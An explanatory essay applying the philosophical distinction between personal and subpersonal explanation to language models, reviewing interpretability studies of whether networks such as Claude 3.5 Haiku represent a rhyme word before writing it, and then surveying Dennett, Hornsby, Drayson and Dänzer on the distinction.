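# Personal and subpersonal levels of explanation applied to language model planning

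## Characters, the networks that produce them, and the question of whose plan it is

Philosophers of mind distinguish two ways of explaining what people do. A personal-level explanation cites what a whole person believes, wants or intends. A subpersonal explanation describes the parts and operations, such as those in the brain, that enable the person to act that way. The distinction is relevant to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Much of the text these networks generate is the speech of some character. Researchers have found that a network can represent a word internally well before outputting it, and that this representation shapes the words in between. This looks like a plan, and when the text is a character's speech, one can ask whether the plan belongs to the character or to the network.

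### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It takes a sequence of tokens, called the context, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this as a conditional distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next one. One run of the network, from context to probabilities, is called a forward pass. A forward pass on "She poured the tea into a" might yield 0.5 for "cup", 0.2 for "mug" and almost 0 for "violin".

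The probabilities come from training. Developers run the network on a huge body of text and adjust its internal parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The usual penalty on a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Training repeats this at every position in every document. A model with only this training is called a base model.

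### From probabilities to a speaker

A forward pass outputs only numbers, which give the probability of each possible next token. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a "bare-bones" model that does nothing until a larger program runs it, and two loops that turn it into a conversational agent. The inner loop samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the network again on the longer context, so a twelve-token reply takes twelve passes. The outer loop alternates between generated text and the user's input.

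The context, rather than the loops, explains why the result sounds like a particular person. Shanahan and colleagues describe how a developer gets a conversation out of a base model by putting a dialogue prompt before the user's words. The prompt contains a preamble describing one of the speakers, some sample dialogue, and the speakers' names as cues. The most likely continuation of such a document is what a person fitting that description would say next. If the preamble describes a patient librarian, the replies come out patient and bookish.

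A character is a speaker or agent that the text portrays, with apparent beliefs, aims and habits. Many writers say "persona" or "simulacrum" instead. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) uses "persona" more strictly. There it means a stable profile of dispositions that one can recognise on another occasion and interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits, so a character with only one line would hardly qualify.

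Most people now talk to models that have been through post-training, a later stage of training in which developers give the network dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the parameters so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. The Assistant is the character whose turns the network learns to write. The network still takes in a context and returns probabilities, and the program still draws one token at a time.

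The only new input to each pass is the token just drawn. But in a transformer, the type of network that nearly all current language models use, a later pass can also use intermediate results that the network computed at earlier positions in the text. This matters for planning because results computed at the end of one line of verse are still available while the network produces the next line, even though they don't appear in the text.

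### Simulators and simulacra

The best-known version of the idea that a language model simulates characters is *Simulators* (2022), an essay published shortly before the release of ChatGPT by a writer who uses the name janus. *Simulators* argues against treating OpenAI's GPT models as agents with goals. The same network will continue the speech of a hero or of the hero's enemy, and will just as readily produce the blunder that ruins either of them, so it is hard to credit the network with the goals of any one character. janus compared the network to the laws of physics. Everything a student does while failing an exam obeys those laws, but people attribute the failure to the student rather than to physics. janus calls the network a simulator, meaning a rule that continues a text from any starting point. The characters are simulacra, which appear and disappear as the rule is applied, sometimes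 several in one scene.

janus also saw that a penalty on single tokens does not make the future irrelevant. What a writer puts down now often depends on where the writer is heading, so a network can sometimes predict the present token better by taking account of a later one. It has a reason to do this only so far as it helps with the present token.

The comparison with physics has a limit, and janus warned against pressing it. While the laws of physics hold no information about any particular student, a trained network may hold quite a lot about a particular character. A few months later, Andreas (2022) made that claim precise in *Language Models as Agent Models*, arguing that in predicting the next word, language models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of other agents the text mentions. Andreas also argued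 that these representations influence the generated text much as a speaker's state of mind influences speech.

A toy experiment illustrates both claims. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has a single author, and no article states its author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each ten propositions long, and trained a small network on them. A linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for the first type of author, 89% of the samples it generated matched what that type of author would write.

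The second result is stronger evidence, since a classifier can find information that the network never uses. The experiment still uses a tiny artificial world, and Andreas grants that real models infer an author's state much less cleanly. The trained network contradicts itself from one article to the next, and Andreas concludes that the network as a whole does not have any author's beliefs. It has information about an author's beliefs, which guides what it writes. A network can therefore represent what someone intends without having that intention itself.

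In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues adopted janus's vocabulary and warned that a character can seem to have made a choice when it hasn't. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it. They argue that the chatbot instead gives answers consistent with its earlier ones and names an object that fits at the end, without having picked one at the start. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

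This is good evidence against a fixed choice. It is weaker evidence against an internal leaning towards one object, because random sampling can still produce a different one. Either way, a character's claim to have "thought of something" is poor evidence that anything in the network corresponds to the thought, and finding out requires looking inside the network.

### The persona selection model

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave these ideas a name in February 2026. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, say openly that the ideas are not new, and credit janus, Andreas and Shanahan among others. They make two core claims:

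- During pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, the network becomes a predictor capable of simulating many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its training text.
- Post-training refines the network's model of one of these personas, the Assistant, and people who use an AI assistant are mainly interacting with that persona.

The wording of the second claim depends on the distinction between an "AI assistant", which is the whole deployed system, and "the Assistant", which is the character in the dialogue. Marks and colleagues call the Assistant a very different type of entity from the network. They think it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, even if it is risky to talk about the network that way. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *The persona selection model*, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology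 people discuss without supposing that he exists.

A small test shows that the network can run as usual without producing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model with full post-training, a request for a poem about cats, but left out the formatting that marks a conversation. Instead of a poem, the network closed a quotation mark and wrote the technical metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for computer code, as though the request had been a line of text inside such a file. The separation is not complete, since they also report that some of the Assistant's preferences show up in text outside its own turns.

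Research on model internals supports the same view. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded the internal activity of models while they played a range of characters. The main direction along which the characters differed aligned with the difference between the default Assistant and the rest. The paper concludes that post-training moves a model towards one region of this space of personas but ties it there only loosely.

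Researchers have not settled how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant accounts for, and Marks and colleagues leave open whether post-training also gives the network goals of its own. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) suggests that, insofar as a model has a self, that self is the Assistant. Philosophers also disagree about what a character is. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters exist and really have beliefs and intentions, whereas *Fictionalism about Personas* treats them as fictional characters that the model generates.

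### What David wants and what the network computes

Marks and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a short story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed from an opening they supplied. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, not knowing that he has been after the same job for months. David puts his own ambitions first and writes her a lukewarm reference.

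The reference was lukewarm because David wants the vice-presidency. That explains the reference and lets a reader guess how David will behave if Linda rings to ask how it went. The word "lukewarm" also has an explanation in terms of the network, which, given the preceding tokens, assigned the word enough probability for the program to draw it. This second explanation doesn't attribute David's ambition to the network. The two are still connected because, as Marks and colleagues point out, a completion like this one requires the network to model what David and Linda believe and want, and what the story's implied author is trying to do.

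David's scheme is easy to attribute to him because we can read in the story that he wants the job and what he does to get it. Attribution is harder when the only sign of a plan is inside the network.

### A couplet with its last word settled early

Suppose a model is writing a story in which a poet recites a couplet. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the second ends with "starving rabbit". The story doesn't describe the poet choosing a rhyme. But before the second line began, the network had an internal representation of "rabbit", and that representation influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

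The poet is an addition to the original example, but the couplet and the early "rabbit" come from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). That article summarizes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports in full. *What's the plan?* (2026) has since looked for similar planning in a wider range of models.

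The question is whether the plan to end on "rabbit" belongs to the character or to the predictor. The predictor is the trained network whose computation produces the poet's words, described in terms of what it was trained to do, which is predict text. The same network, considered purely as a mechanism, is called the host network. Whether the predictor is an agent with an aim of its own is disputed, and a mechanism can do what its training shaped it to do without wanting anything.

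The question may be determinate, meaning that the facts fix one correct answer whether or not anyone knows it. If so, the plan is either the poet's or the predictor's, and anyone who gives the wrong answer has made a factual mistake.

Alternatively, the two answers may be compatible. "The poet was leading up to 'rabbit'" and "the network represented 'rabbit' before the line began" would then both be true of the same process, the first at the personal level and the second at the subpersonal level.

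Or there may be no fact about whether the plan belongs to the poet or the predictor. Someone could know every number in the network and every word of the story and still find nothing in either that determines the answer.

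## Evidence that networks represent words before writing them

To show that a network represents "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with it, researchers have to identify the representation among the network's internal numbers, then change it and see whether the line changes too.

### Features and interventions

At every token, a transformer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at a single token. The raw numbers are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated things.

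A transcoder is a second network that researchers train to imitate an MLP in a more readable form. Given the MLP's input h, the transcoder computes z = f(W₁h + b₁) and predicts the MLP's output as W₂z + b₂. Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is much longer than h, but nearly all its entries are zero on any one input. Each entry is a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. For example, a feature that responds to mentions of rabbits gets the label "rabbit".

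Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced which features raised or lowered which others, and drew the results as diagrams. Because the diagrams describe the transcoder's imitation of the model rather than the model itself, the researchers treated them as hypotheses and tested them by intervening on the real network. For example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the diagram for this ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". The researchers tested this diagram by steering, which means altering activations to push the output in a chosen direction. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

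### What happens at the line break

In the diagram for the couplet about the carrot, features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", were active on the newline token that ends the first line, before the network had written any of the second. Features for the sound of "grab it", active just before the newline, had activated these candidate features. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the network to improvise, writing most of the second line without regard to its ending until features for rhyme and meaning combined at the last moment to favour "rabbit".

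The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature that they had found in another poem. They tried this at one token after another, and it changed the probability of the final word only at the newline.

The early representation also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted features for making comparisons, which in turn promoted "like", as in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the line to "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is the most informative of the couplet results, because suppression would have changed only the ending if the network had merely stored a word until the line needed one.

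To see whether the effect held beyond one poem, the researchers injected the model's representation of "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It did so even when the word didn't rhyme. For instance, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the steered model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

The 70% figure measures how often the network writes towards a word inserted by someone else, not how often it represents such a word unaided. The evidence that it does so unaided is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some features or the model doesn't always work this way. They describe their case studies as existence proofs and a biased sample, since their method gave them satisfying insight into only about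 a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the couplet result into a general test. They call planning latent when the network doesn't write it out, and they require an internal representation of some later word or concept, t, that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the network to output t, more than one token later.
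- **Backward planning:** the representation causes the network to output a context that licenses t, meaning one in which t fits.

Their example of a case that meets only the first condition is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A network may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the network would have written "is" either way, so representing "Austin" early doesn't affect the word that leads up to it.

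*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter requirement, that the early representation influence all the tokens leading up to the planned word. If influence means changing which word comes out, this would exclude even the rabbit couplet, whose second line begins "His hunger was" with or without the "rabbit" features. Hanna and Ameisen's conditions are more useful here, though they don't settle whether anything that meets them should be called "planning".

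### Writing "an" because "accountant" is coming

The shortest plan that could meet both conditions covers two words. "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an", but only because the word after it is "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen had Claude 4 Sonnet write descriptions of this kind, then removed or rewrote the poor ones by hand. They gave the resulting 458 descriptions, 105 of which needed "an", to five Qwen-3 models ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five got "a" right more than 80% of the time, but only the largest did as well with "an". The two smallest wrote "a" every time.

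In a second task, a model had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". Small models produced the right number after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog", so their mistakes did not always come from failing to work out the answer.

Hanna and Ameisen then intervened on the features for the coming word. When they set these features to zero on examples that a model had got right, the model became worse at choosing "an". When they raised the same features to five times their usual strength on examples it had got wrong, it became much better. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention made much difference where the right answer was "a", presumably because a model writes "a" by default unless something in its computation favors "an".

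This could be explained without planning in two ways. The "accountant" feature might just happen to raise the probability of "an" directly. But when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that only direct effects remained, the interventions became much weaker. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features, including some that promote "a" or "an". Alternatively, the network might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that is harder to believe of "is 1 dog", where the interventions also worked. In a third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the models had few features for the coming noun, and intervening on those few had little effect.

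*What's the plan?* reports a similar effect on the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models it covers, which range from 1B to 32B parameters and come from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Its method doesn't use transcoders. The researchers averaged a model's activations over questions whose answer was, say, "elephant" and over questions whose answer was "whale", then took the difference between the two averages. They multiplied this difference by 1.5 and added it to the activation at a single token near the end of a new question. Steering towards "whale" made the models write "a" more often and "an" less often, before they had written any noun.

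The two papers measured different things, so this result need not conflict with the failure of the smallest Qwen-3 models. How often a model writes "an" can shift long before the model reliably gets "an" right. Hanna and Ameisen themselves found features for the upcoming word in models that did badly on the task.

### Does the line prepare for its rhyme?

The evidence on backward planning is mixed for couplets, where the rhyme word is further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete couplets from 985 first lines. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but its internal workings looked different from Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The Qwen model showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending became active, and attention heads then retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the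 first line.

To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. This steering made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, then had the steered model complete them. It used the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the different wording of the steered lines did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

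*What's the plan?* reaches a more positive conclusion with a different test. Its researchers steered models between ten families of rhymes, such as "-ight" and "-ing". They then removed the last word of each second line and had the model supply a new one without seeing the first line. The model had no sign that the line was meant to rhyme, so only the line's wording could point to the original ending. All the models chose a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the family they were steered toward about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

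The steered lines are better evidence because the first line is the same with and without steering, so its subject can't explain why the second lines differ. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word, well before the rhyme, and "bathed in a golden" leaves few good endings other than "light".

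Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while the model chose the last word. Since steering can supply the rhyme whatever the line says, it would be hard to detect whether the wording also contributed modestly. The test in *What's the plan?* removes every source of the rhyme except the line's wording, so it can detect weaker effects. Backward planning in these models is most likely real but slight. In both papers, it increases with model size.

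The open models also seem to settle on a rhyme sound more readily than on a specific word. *What's the plan?* reports that steering towards "night" rather than "light" shifted the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards a whole rhyme family worked better. Early commitment to one word, such as "rabbit", is so far best documented in Claude.

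### A rhyme that is present but unused

Some studies look for plans with a probe, a classifier trained to predict a later word from an earlier activation. A probe only reads the activation, and Hanna and Ameisen explain that this isn't enough to show planning. If a model always printed 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its future output very well, though printing those numbers takes no planning.

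They also found a real case in which a probe could predict a word from activations that seemed to have little effect on it. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the last token of the request. In Llama-3 8B the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then patched the activations at that token, replacing them in every layer with activations recorded from a request that had led to a different animal. The second animal generally appeared less than 10% of the time, and the original animal usually stayed. This may be because a phrase like "A small, curious fox" would work equally well with many other animals, so the model had no need to choose the fox in advance.

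In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both methods on couplets in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They used a probe on the activation at the newline to predict the rhyme word, which came about eight tokens later on average. Probes predicting eight tokens ahead did far better on couplets than on ordinary text, where they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In all three families, the signal at the newline was stronger in larger models.

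For the patching, the researchers used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They put activations from one version into a run on the other and counted how often the second line rhymed with the last word of the patched-in version. The table gives the results for four of the models when activations were replaced at every layer at once. Each percentage comes from 100 generated lines.

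| Model | Patch at last word of first line | Patch at newline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the newline. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, patches to the last word stopped working around layer 30 of 62, just as patches to the newline started to work. The newline patches reached a success rate of 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the newline, and replacing only those heads' contributions at the newline produced the other rhyme 57% of the time.

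In the other models, attention heads at the newline probably copy some information about the rhyme from the word before it, and later computation doesn't use that information. Attention heads can still read the rhyme word directly, since it remains in the context. If Ma and Rui had run only the probes, they could have reported plans at the newline in all three families.

### Where the intervention is made

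The first column of the table shows that the network uses the end of the first line when it writes the end of the second, which any rhyming system must do. It does not show that the network has already selected an ending, because patching "fear" over "fright" in an early layer is almost the same as editing the prompt. The model then rhymes with "fear", as it would have if a person had typed that word. The same caution applies to the rhyme steering in *What's the plan?*, which worked on the last word in every model, typically in the lower layers. The paper's evidence for planning comes from the effect on the intermediate words.

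The newline is a better place to test because it has no rhyme sound of its own, so the network must have computed any rhyme information it uses there or moved it from an earlier token. In *What's the plan?*, steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and even there it was a little less effective than steering at the last word. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward draw on both the last word and the newline. Claude 3.5 Haiku may also have drawn on the last word of the first line, which Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse.

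Steering a model just before the rhyme also may not test planning, because the rhyme is the next word. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, repeated the rabbit couplet intervention on two small open models, using poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only at one token. The pattern looked like Anthropic's, and Jacopin at first presented it as a replication. But that token was the last in the prompt, where "around" would be the next word. A correction in July 2026 stated that the newline had no causal effect in these models.

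Jacopin followed this up in September with *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), which covers four open models with 0.6B to 2.6B parameters. This time Jacopin injected a word at the newline and had the models write the whole last line. In one set of 720 lines, the injected word appeared as the first word 703 times, and the rhyme six words later did not change. Jacopin had searched for features that push a particular word into the output, so this method could have missed a feature that represents a word to be written later. A final experiment avoided that weakness by using no features. Jacopin replaced the newline's whole activation, in every layer, with one from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch.

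Jacopin calls this "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", which seems right. The models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the experiments provide no evidence about what happens in Claude.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a later and more capable model. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the newline mentioned a rabbit several times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them, at the newline only. One resulting line was "His hunger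 was like a ferocious mouse".

This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter most in a different layer, or that the conversion back into an activation may be imperfect. They also warn that the descriptions can contain false details, so the steering is better evidence than the description. Still, researchers using a second method on a second Claude model found a representation of "rabbit" at the same place, and altering it changed the line.

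### Size, family and training

Larger models generally show more planning, but size can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3.1 70B barely used the newline, whereas Gemma 2 9B, with about an eighth as many parameters, did use it. Nobody has shown why the Gemma models differ.

Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that planning is slow to appear for two reasons. Backward planning is hard to learn because the network needs both a representation of the target and a way of working back from it that suits the case at hand. Pre-training also does little to penalize a lack of planning. If the network wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the error increases its loss on that one token, but the training text then supplies the correct "an" and the network continues from there. A model that trained on its own output would have to continue from its mistake. This fits a finding in *What's the plan?* that models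 trained further as assistants tend to score higher on measures of planning than their base versions, though that comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Steering the rhyme also worked in the base versions, which had only learned to predict text, so the mechanism does not depend on a network learning to write the Assistant's turns. But a base model completing a couplet may still be portraying a poet, and the plan could be the poet's.

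### Whose target word?

None of these experiments was designed to show whose aim the target word serves, and the prompts provide little evidence about it. Most of the poems follow a label such as "A rhyming couplet:", with no named speaker, no description of what the speaker wants and no one who might want something else. The word "rabbit" would suit both a poet who wanted a good rhyme and a network trained to predict how couplets go.

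The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues injected is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, including misspellings. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that their planning features seem simply to represent a word and aren't specific to planning. A feature of this kind identifies the coming word, but doesn't indicate that a character intends to say it or that the network is predicting it.

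In its account for general readers, Anthropic discussed the couplet under the heading "Does Claude plan its rhymes?" The name "Claude" can refer to the network or to the character it was trained to write, and the result of the experiment does not depend on which one Anthropic meant.

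## What the distinction between personal and subpersonal explanation is

One could explain the last word of the couplet by what the poet wanted, a rhyme for "grab it", or by what happened in the network, where a "rabbit" feature was active at the newline. Philosophers have argued about how these two types of explanation relate since 1969, when Daniel Dennett introduced the terms "personal" and "sub-personal" in *Content and Consciousness*. Dennett was writing about human beings and used pain as his example.

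### Pain and nerves

Suppose a woman holds her hand under a tap while the water heats up, then pulls it away. If someone asks why, she will say that it hurt. If they then ask how she could tell that it hurt, or how she got from the pain to the movement, she has nothing useful to add. She didn't infer the pain from some other sign, and pain is an ordinary reason to move one's hand.

Dennett thought that an explanation in terms of persons stops once we have said that a person is in pain, that she knows where it hurts and that this made her react. These terms leave nothing more to say, so anyone who wants a different explanation has to talk about brains and nerves instead of people and their sensations. Hornsby (2000) sets out this argument in *Personal and Sub-Personal*.

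Nerve endings in the skin fire faster as the water gets hotter, fibres carry the signals to the spinal cord and brain, and other signals travel out to the muscles of the arm. This account of the nerves explains how she can feel heat and respond to it, and why she might have left her hand in the water if it had been anaesthetised. But it doesn't show that pulling her hand away was sensible. According to Hornsby, Dennett's discussion was meant to bring out this kind of difference. Pain compels a person to move, but not in the way that a law of nature makes a muscle contract when a nerve fires.

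*Content and Consciousness* rejects both the view that pain is a non-physical thing existing alongside the nerves and the view that a pain is identical with some event in the brain. Dennett thinks both mistakes come from looking for pain in a type of explanation where it doesn't belong.

The idea has roots in the work of Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that some questions about people go wrong because the questioner expects an answer about internal machinery. Hornsby's example is "How does she move her hand when she wants to?" If the questioner is asking for some further thing she does to move it, the right answer is "She just can". If the questioner is asking what about her brain and nervous system gives her this ability, there is a long scientific answer.

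### Hornsby's defence of the early Dennett

In many sciences, an account of the parts also explains what an account of the whole explains. The gas laws relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and the motion of its molecules explains why those laws hold. Hornsby argues that explaining people's actions is different. When we explain what someone did by her reasons, we make it intelligible as something a rational being would do. No description of events inside her can do this, because it leaves out the person.

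On this reading, anyone who uses Dennett's distinction must accept that personal explanations are real explanations, not placeholders for a future science. They also must not expect to answer questions about a person's reasons with facts about her parts.

Hornsby supports this with an argument about Descartes, who held that the soul moves the body by moving a gland in the middle of the brain. When I raise my hand, the soul presumably intends the hand to rise, since nobody raising a hand is concerned with glands. But the soul can move the hand only by moving the gland, and a rational being can move one thing by means of another only if it knows how the two are connected. I can ring a bell in the next room by pulling a cord because I know that the cord rings the bell. The soul doesn't know how the gland is connected to the hand, so its power over the hand is a mystery.

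Hornsby argues that Descartes's account lacks a person, who can simply move her hand when she wants to. The usual diagnosis is that Descartes went wrong by making the soul immaterial, but Hornsby replies that a piece of brain in the same position wouldn't know how to work a hand either.

Hornsby expects physicalists, who hold that everything mental is physical, to protest that they never credited a piece of brain with such knowledge. The protest has some force. Her argument shows that no part of a person can take over the role of the person who acts. It gives weaker support to the claim that facts about all the parts together could never account for a person's reasons, since a physicalist can say that having reasons consists in being organised in the right way as a whole.

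Hornsby's view has an attractive consequence for the sciences of the mind. If facts about the brain don't have to repeat what we say about people's reasons, the brain doesn't need parts laid out like a person's beliefs and inferences. Hornsby mentions connectionist models, which are networks of simple connected units. On her view, people could still have beliefs if the brain worked like one of these networks, though some philosophers had thought they could not. Likewise, if a search through the brain's parts found nothing resembling an intention, that would not show that the person lacked one.

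### Reasons and causes

Hornsby and other philosophers connect Dennett's distinction with one made by Wilfrid Sellars. Sellars separated the "space of reasons", where we ask whether a thought or action is justified, from the realm of causes, where we ask what law or mechanism produced it. Many readers have since taken "personal" to mean "concerned with reasons" and "subpersonal" to mean "concerned with causes".

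In a survey of how philosophers have used the terms, *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Drayson (2014) argues that this reading departs from Dennett in several ways. Dennett's example was pain, a sensation, whereas the space of reasons mainly concerns beliefs and desires. Dennett's distinction also separates whole people from their parts, and Hornsby thinks that contrast is at most half of what the distinction involves. Drayson also holds that Dennett wanted to allow psychological explanations of the parts. In the 1960s psychologists began to divide a capacity such as seeing depth into simpler ones, such as telling two inputs apart, and to assign each of these to a subsystem. The subsystems were described as if they were small, rather stupid people. This avoids an endless regress of people inside people as long as each is simpler than the one it helps to explain and the last ones are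 plainly mechanical.

The objection about pain does little to undermine Hornsby's view, which treats moving one's hand because it hurts as intelligible in the same way as moving it for a reason. The label "reasons versus causes" doesn't fit Hornsby's view. If you get on a bus because you think it goes to Westminster, you would have got on a different bus if you had thought differently. Hornsby counts that as a causal fact, and one we can see only when we are talking about people.

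The historical evidence is mixed. Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, points out that in 1969 Dennett firmly rejected crediting parts of the brain with beliefs or inferences, and came to accept it only in the 1970s. This counts against Drayson's account of why Dennett drew the distinction. Hornsby thinks that Dennett abandoned the original distinction when he changed his mind. Dänzer thinks it more likely that Dennett kept the distinction and revised his view of what we can sensibly say about parts of the brain. Dennett never announced a change in what the terms meant, which favours Dänzer's reading.

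### Explanations, states and statements

Philosophers now apply "personal" and "subpersonal" to states, events, processes and mechanisms as well as to explanations. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, argues that this causes confusion, because the distinction is between kinds of explanation and doesn't establish what kinds of things exist.

A personal explanation and a subpersonal explanation can refer to the same thing. According to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, believing something means standing in a computational relation to an internal representation. If Fodor is right, "she took an umbrella because she believed it would rain" and a detailed account of her brain's computations may both refer to one state. They are still different explanations, but it makes no sense to ask whether the state itself is personal or subpersonal. Other theories give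 different accounts of what belief is, and the distinction is compatible with all of them.

The same caution applies to the "rabbit" feature. An explanation that cites it as one step in the network's operations is subpersonal, but it doesn't follow that the feature itself is subpersonal, or that someone who talks about a plan can't be referring to it.

Drayson distinguishes horizontal from vertical explanations. A horizontal explanation of why a window broke when it did describes the events that led up to the break, such as someone throwing a stone. A vertical explanation of why glass shatters as it does describes its molecular structure. On Drayson's account, personal explanations are horizontal and cite a person's earlier mental states, while subpersonal explanations are vertical and account for a person's capacities by the capacities of her parts.

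Dänzer offers counterexamples to both halves of this. Paul can pick out flying mammals because he knows that bats are the only ones and knows what they look like. This explanation is surely personal, but Paul's knowledge doesn't come before his ability in the way the throw comes before the breakage. Conversely, psychologists explain how a listener understands a sentence by describing a sequence of processes in different subsystems. That explanation is horizontal, since it runs from earlier events to later ones, but nobody would call it personal.

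Dänzer therefore starts from single descriptive statements and classifies explanations by the statements they contain:

- A statement is personal if it is transparently about a person's mental events or intentional actions. Mental events here include states, such as beliefs.
- A statement is subpersonal if it is transparently about a person's parts or internal organisation.

A statement is transparently about something if anyone who fully understands the statement and has the relevant concept would find it obvious that it is about that thing. Dänzer needs the word "transparently" because of theories like Fodor's, on which "Paul believes that snow is white" and "Paul has an internal state that represents snow as white and functions as a belief" turn out, on analysis, to be about the same thing. Even if such a theory is right, this isn't obvious, so the first statement is still personal and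 the second subpersonal.

Since an explanation has a part that states what needs explaining and a part that explains it, this gives four combinations:

| What needs explaining | What explains it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | Personal | She pulled her hand away because it hurt. |
| Subpersonal | Subpersonal | The muscle contracted because a nerve fired. |
| Personal | Subpersonal | She can feel heat because some of her nerve endings respond to it. |
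| Subpersonal | Personal | Her heart beat faster because she was frightened. |

Under this definition, "Paul has a tear in his right calf muscle" counts as subpersonal, although it has nothing to do with Paul's mind. Dänzer accepts this odd result. Excluding such cases would require drawing a line between the parts of the body that matter to the mind and those that don't, and philosophers disagree about where to draw it.

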